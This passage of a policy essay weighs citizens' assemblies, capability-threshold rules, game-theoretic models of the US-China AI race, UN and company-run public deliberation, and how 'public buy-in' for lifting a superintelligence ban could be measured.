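A standing panel could save time without rushing the discussion as much. Organisers would recruit perhaps 100 people by lottery, teach them the basics of AI once, and replace a third of them every six months. When a new question arose, the panel could meet within weeks. Rose mentions a similar idea, a permanent "People's Constitutional AI Council". Rose had seen early public input exercises that companies and governments could easily keep separate from their real decisions.

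A standing panel also has drawbacks. Members who serve for a year or more become less like the public they were drawn from, and they may come to depend on the permanent staff who brief them. Lobbyists also have time to get to know the members. Organisers working at short notice may find only witnesses who are always available, many of whom work for AI companies or campaign groups. East Belgium avoids some of these problems by drawing a new assembly for each subject, but recruiting each one takes time. Its experience is evidence that a permanent system can keep running, but doesn't establish that such a system can respond quickly.

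A different approach is to use rules with capability thresholds. A panel deliberates slowly, in advance, about what should happen if AI systems become able to do something dangerous. It might recommend, for example, that a developer be required to withhold a model for 90 days if independent testers find that the model can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. Once parliament has passed the rule, a regulator can apply it overnight.

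The weak point is the measurement. Empty hospital beds are easy to count, but testers may disagree about what an AI model can do, and the next danger may be one that nobody listed. People who deliberated about an imagined system might also have wanted something different for the real one.

The two remedies would work better together. The threshold would start the 90-day delay, and a standing panel would use that time to hear evidence about the actual model and advise the regulator on whether to extend, change or end the restriction. Members would answer only one narrow question, so their deliberation would lose less depth than if they started from the beginning. If they could not agree in time, the restriction would lapse unless the regulator gave public reasons for keeping it. This combination is untested for AI, and a government could try it first on a less dangerous capability.

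### When resistance is justified

Some resistance to a panel's advice is useful. Members study one danger for a few days. An elected government also has to pay for hospitals and flood defences from the same budget, and protect the rights of people the panel may not have considered. White notes that most scholars of public participation, including the organisers of Japan's poll, accept that elected bodies should have the last word.

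Maryland's delay had one benefit of this kind. The 2017 framework used age to break ties between patients, favouring those under 50 and putting those 85 or over last. Civil rights advocates objected, and the 2022 version replaced age with further medical assessment and then a lottery. If the governor had made the first version compulsory at once, hospitals might have had to apply the age rule during Covid-19. The framework's designers had also overruled the forums by leaving out a patient's value to others, because most specialists in medical ethics oppose giving essential workers priority on this basis. These are good reasons to revise a plan, but they don't explain why the state had none.

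Japan's cabinet also had a legitimate reason to hesitate, because ministers could not responsibly close the nuclear plants without deciding where the spent fuel would go. Earlier governments had promised Aomori that it would not become the final disposal site, yet the national debate had focused on nuclear power's share of electricity, with little discussion of spent fuel.

The next government's behaviour is harder to defend, because it never explained what was wrong with the public's conclusions. In 2013 its industry minister said he would rather listen carefully to people's opinions than use "some type of yes/no questionnaire". He was apparently referring to the deliberative poll, in which 285 people had spent two days discussing the options and rated each on an 11-point scale.

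## When no single government can decide

A minister or parliament can make a panel's advice binding only inside one country. Japan's government could have closed its own nuclear plants after the 2012 deliberative poll, whatever its neighbours did. But if one country stops a dangerous kind of AI development, companies elsewhere can continue it, and there is no world legislature to make a panel's advice law everywhere. Governments can sign a treaty, but it does not bind states that refuse to join.

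Each government also has a reason not to go first. A country that slows its own AI companies gives up income and perhaps military strength but gets only part of the resulting safety. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for slower progress in September 2026, he wrote that companies in democracies could slow down only as far as America's lead over China allowed, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026).

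### The race as a stag hunt

Hélène Landemore, who defends lawmaking by lottery-chosen bodies, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, think that governments can overcome this fear. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) starts from two nested races. American companies compete with one another, while the United States competes with China. Companies and officials oppose binding rules at home by arguing that China would then win, so the race with China helps to keep the race between companies going.

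People often describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. Landemore and Tang think both races are closer to a stag hunt, a game named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Each hunter would rather have a share of the stag and settles for a hare only after losing confidence in the others. In AI, the stag represents development slow enough to be made safe, and the hare represents a temporary lead.

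The table below shows a stag hunt between two countries, with invented values. The first number in each cell is what country A gets, the second is what country B gets, and higher is better.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. If both slow down, each gets 4, and a country that switched to racing alone would get 3. If both race, each gets 2, and a country that slowed down alone would get nothing. Both prefer the first outcome, but they can get stuck in the second.

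Suppose A thinks that B will slow down with probability p. Slowing down is worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. A should slow down if p is more than two-thirds, so nobody has to force it to if it is confident enough in B.

Landemore and Tang conclude that countries and companies need assurance rather than a world authority that can coerce them. Assurance requires verification and a witness that every side finds credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised part of the verification by agreeing to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. But the companies would hire these evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so a rival company would have little reason to trust the findings, and a rival government even less. To address this, Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent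 of both the leading AI companies and national governments.

### If the game is a prisoner's dilemma

The argument depends on a shared slowdown (4) being worth more than racing alone (3). Landemore and Tang say it is, because a short lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that thinks disaster is unlikely may disagree. If both governments value racing alone at 5 instead of 3, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would have preferred 4. Assurance doesn't help here, because a government that is certain its rival has slowed down will still race.

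A rough calculation shows how likely catastrophe would have to be for a government to prefer a shared slowdown to racing alone. Suppose that winning the race alone is worth 10 to a government, a catastrophe is worth −20, and a shared slowdown is worth 4. If racing alone leads to catastrophe with probability q, its average value is 10(1 − q) − 20q, or 10 − 30q. This is less than 4 only when q is above 20 per cent. With these numbers, a government that puts the risk at 30 per cent is in a stag hunt, and one that puts it at 1 per cent is in a prisoner's dilemma. The game therefore depends on the kind of estimate that forecasters could not agree on after months of discussion. One government that puts the risk at 1 per cent is enough to keep both racing, because the other can predict that it will race.

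Public statements don't show which game governments are in. President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Eunews reports that China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition", partly in reply to Amodei's support for restricting China's access to advanced chips. Governments that distrust each other might talk this way in either game. In GZERO Media's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer says that neither country is willing to slow down, although the two discussed a bilateral channel on AI at their summit.

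A prisoner's dilemma has remedies too, but they are closer to the coercion that Landemore and Tang want to avoid. If other countries could impose a penalty of more than 1 on any country that raced alone, racing alone would be worth less than 4, and the game would become a stag hunt. In a contest that lasts for years, each side can also threaten to start racing again if the other cheats, though this threat is useless if a short lead is enough to win. Both remedies need verification, because countries can't punish cheating they haven't detected. Verification is therefore worth developing in either game, but the case for a trusted witness is much weaker if the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

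Verification tools are not ready. The declaration "Pacing the Frontier", which Amodei signed, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop them, according to a talk on archive.tw (2026).

### Whether rivals would trust an assembly

Members of an assembly can't inspect a data centre themselves. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post from August 2026, argues that assemblies are poorly suited to diagnosing technical incidents, partly because the details might be information hazards. It suggests they instead set limits on emergency action in advance. A global assembly could similarly decide how fast development may go and question the inspectors in public, but governments would still have to trust the inspectors.

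States accept nuclear inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency partly because they negotiated the rules, sit on the agency's board and can object to individual inspectors. An assembly independent of governments would offer none of these safeguards, so defence ministries could trust it less, even though its independence makes it credible to the public.

The membership would also cause trouble. If 100 seats were allocated by population, China would have about 17 and the United States about four. The American government might refuse to accept the assembly's judgement on American companies, and would probably ask whether the Chinese members were free to disagree with their government. The Chinese government could ask who had paid for the assembly and chosen its witnesses. Extra seats for the countries that lead in AI might reassure both governments, but the assembly would no longer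 represent everyone equally.

The public may value the outcomes differently from its leaders, which counts in the proposal's favour. Dima (2026), in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*, reports on a poll for Politico in the United States, Canada and four European countries. In several of these countries, many respondents said they would accept their own country falling behind if this allowed a safer approach to AI. People who think this way have payoffs like those in the stag hunt. An assembly could make it harder for an elected government to ignore their views. However, the poll did not cover China, whose leaders don't face competitive elections.

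### Assemblies drawn from the whole world

Organisers brought such a group together for the Global Assembly of 2021, on the climate and ecological crisis. They drew locations by lottery, giving densely populated places a higher chance. Local organisations recruited people near each location, and a second lottery picked 100 of them as members. The assembly met online, and the local organisations helped members with interpretation and internet access. This selection method avoids the need for a worldwide address list, which doesn't exist, but it gives the local organisations considerable influence over who enters the second lottery.

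Members wrote a declaration and presented it at that year's UN climate conference in Glasgow. The negotiators had not commissioned it and did not have to reply.

A successor on climate and food systems had a closer link to its intended audience, because its organisers worked with the Brazilian government, host of the 2025 UN climate conference. In *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Davies writes that 100 participants chosen by lottery spent more than 40 hours learning and then made recommendations. He presents it as proof that global deliberation can connect to global decisions, but names no decision that changed because of it. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) had hoped the new institution would go on to educate millions of people about AI.

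Landemore doubts there is time to do all this for AI. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023), she had supported a global assembly alongside local ones. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August 2026, instead proposes starting with a faster method and adding slower ones if time allows:

| Stage | Who takes part | Result |
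|---|---|---|
| Consultation through AI chatbots | Perhaps hundreds of millions of users, each answering a model's questions | A first draft of a global constitution for AI, within months |
| Live online deliberation | People who talk to one another, with AI facilitators | A richer text, which can correct or replace the draft |
| Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible | Panels in every country, then a global assembly | A text that confirms, amends or replaces the earlier ones |

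The first stage would use products such as ChatGPT and Meta AI because they reach more people than any government can. Landemore accepts that users of these products may not represent humanity and that a model may distort what people tell it. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. She would publish results by region so that disagreements between places such as Europe and Africa stay visible.

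This stage fits badly with the argument Landemore and Tang made a month later, that a credible witness has to be independent of the AI companies. The companies would gather and summarise the public's views on their own products. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies don't own the result, but by then the companies' draft could already have determined which questions people discuss.

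Courts could not enforce the constitution. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades as governments and campaigners cited it. She expects states that refused to take part to lose diplomatic credibility, access to joint safety research and favourable terms for chips. The chip penalty would be hard to apply to the United States, since American companies design most of the leading AI chips.

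### The Citizens' Track at the United Nations

Some campaigners want to add public deliberation to an existing forum. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet companies, researchers and civic groups to exchange practices and look for common approaches. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

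On the opening day, Tim Davies, Octavia Field Reid, Susan Oman and Rich Wilson published a white paper calling for a "citizens' track" in AI governance. Community assemblies around the world would discuss AI, and "docking points" would connect them to international meetings. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* describes a docking point as a space where leaders hear, consider and engage with the evidence from these assemblies. This could mean public input to the agenda before a session, speaking time for a global assembly, and a record of how the input affected the discussion, which would be a mild form of a duty to respond.

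The campaigners have many public processes to connect. University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) reports that a case book they launched with the white paper covers more than 80 such processes on AI over five years, with over 200,000 participants. Probably few of those participants had a direct way to reach an international negotiator. Davies gives an example of how public input can change policy when a government body has asked for it. In 2025 England's education department commissioned classroom discussions on AI with more than 1,000 students, and he reports that they led to changes in the government's standards for generative AI in schools.

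The proposal had only a marginal place in the Geneva programme. It was presented at a breakfast roundtable, an official side event, and a second event followed on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes another meeting held immediately afterwards, where participants asked for more openness about how the agenda was shaped and for more than symbolic inclusion. The UN's summary of the session does not mention a citizens' track.

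The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Citizens' Track on AI published recommendations for it on 31 July and began designing a toolkit for community assemblies in September. Speaking time for these assemblies on the agenda and a written reply to them would be fair signs of the Track's progress. Even if both happen, the assemblies would be advising a forum that can only advise governments.

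A small trial in 2023 showed a cheaper way to connect the public to a summit. Members of the People's Panel on AI spent four days following Britain's AI Safety Summit, questioned experts who had attended, and wrote recommendations. One option in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) is to extend this by holding regional panels before a summit and sending public delegates to it.

### Deliberation run for AI companies

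An AI company can change its products in every country at once without a treaty, so some researchers have taken the public's views directly to the companies. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans which principles a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on one another's statements on the online platform Polis. Researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained an experimental model on it. Landemore reports that this model gave less biased answers in some areas than one trained on Anthropic's own text.

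The experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from the experiment about respecting disability rights. But in January 2026 it published a new constitution that, by Landemore's account, a small internal team had written with help from the model and a few outside experts, but not from the public. The 2023 participants had only submitted statements and voted, without hearing witnesses or discussing the principles together, so the exercise was closer to an opinion poll than to a mini-public.

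In 2022 Meta and Stanford University ran a forum in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries deliberated in small online groups about harassment in virtual reality. Two later forums, each with more than 1,000 people, covered chatbots, including how open they should be with users and how long companies should keep data. These forums show that large international deliberation is practical. Landemore wants Meta to make them permanent. She describes them as one-off pilots that measured sentiment, and she mentions no product that Meta changed as a result. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to develop ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

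In each case the company or its partners set the question. Participants could say how a chatbot should treat its users, but nobody asked them whether the company should build a more powerful model or how quickly. The company also decides what to do with the answers, and participants have no enforceable contract with it. A consumer regulator might act if a company falsely claimed that its product followed the public's rules, but not if the company simply ignored them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a framework for evaluating such efforts, which could help outsiders spot an empty exercise but would not let them enforce a result.

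A stronger arrangement would give the public a role in governing the company. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have suggested that a citizens' assembly drawn from all over the world could replace or join OpenAI's appointed board, according to Democracy Without Borders. If OpenAI's legal documents gave the assembly a vote, its decisions could bind OpenAI but not its rivals, so the assembly would still fear slowing down alone.

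### What would count as public buy-in

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks, to be lifted only once there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that such AI can be developed safely and controllably. The statement doesn't specify which public it means, how to measure that public's support, or who would decide whether the condition had been met.

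Current polls suggest that AI development is far from having broad public support. Hendrix compares five American polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 per cent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63 per cent of Americans supported pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. In the Politico poll, support for a pause ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain, while 30 to 40 per cent in each of the six countries wanted development to continue for its benefits.

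These polls can't show what would change people's minds, which is what the condition requires. The five American polls each worded the question differently, and their results differed by up to 22 points, so someone who wanted to lift the ban could look for the wording that gave the most favorable result. The wording, the countries and the threshold would have to be public before anyone collected the data. People would also need a real proposal to judge, including who would build the system, what the safety tests had found, who would share the benefits and whether anyone could switch the system off.

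Good evidence would probably combine mini-publics with a representative survey or a referendum. Several mini-publics in each region could test whether support lasts after members question witnesses on both sides. Their approval would not be enough because, as Lafont argues, the rest of the public has not been through the same process. A survey or referendum held after the mini-publics had published their reasons would show whether the wider public agreed. A consultation run by an AI company should not count, and neither should a survey in a country where people are afraid to answer honestly.

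Setting the threshold for lifting the ban is harder. A simple majority of the world's adults could lift it against the wishes of most people in several regions, even though those people would share the danger. Requiring, say, 60 per cent in every region would prevent this, but would let one region block all the others. Such a veto is easier to defend here than in a vote on a new safeguard, because it would keep a protection in place and wrongly lifting the ban might be irreversible. But it could also delay any benefits of superintelligence, so the survey would have to ask about those too.
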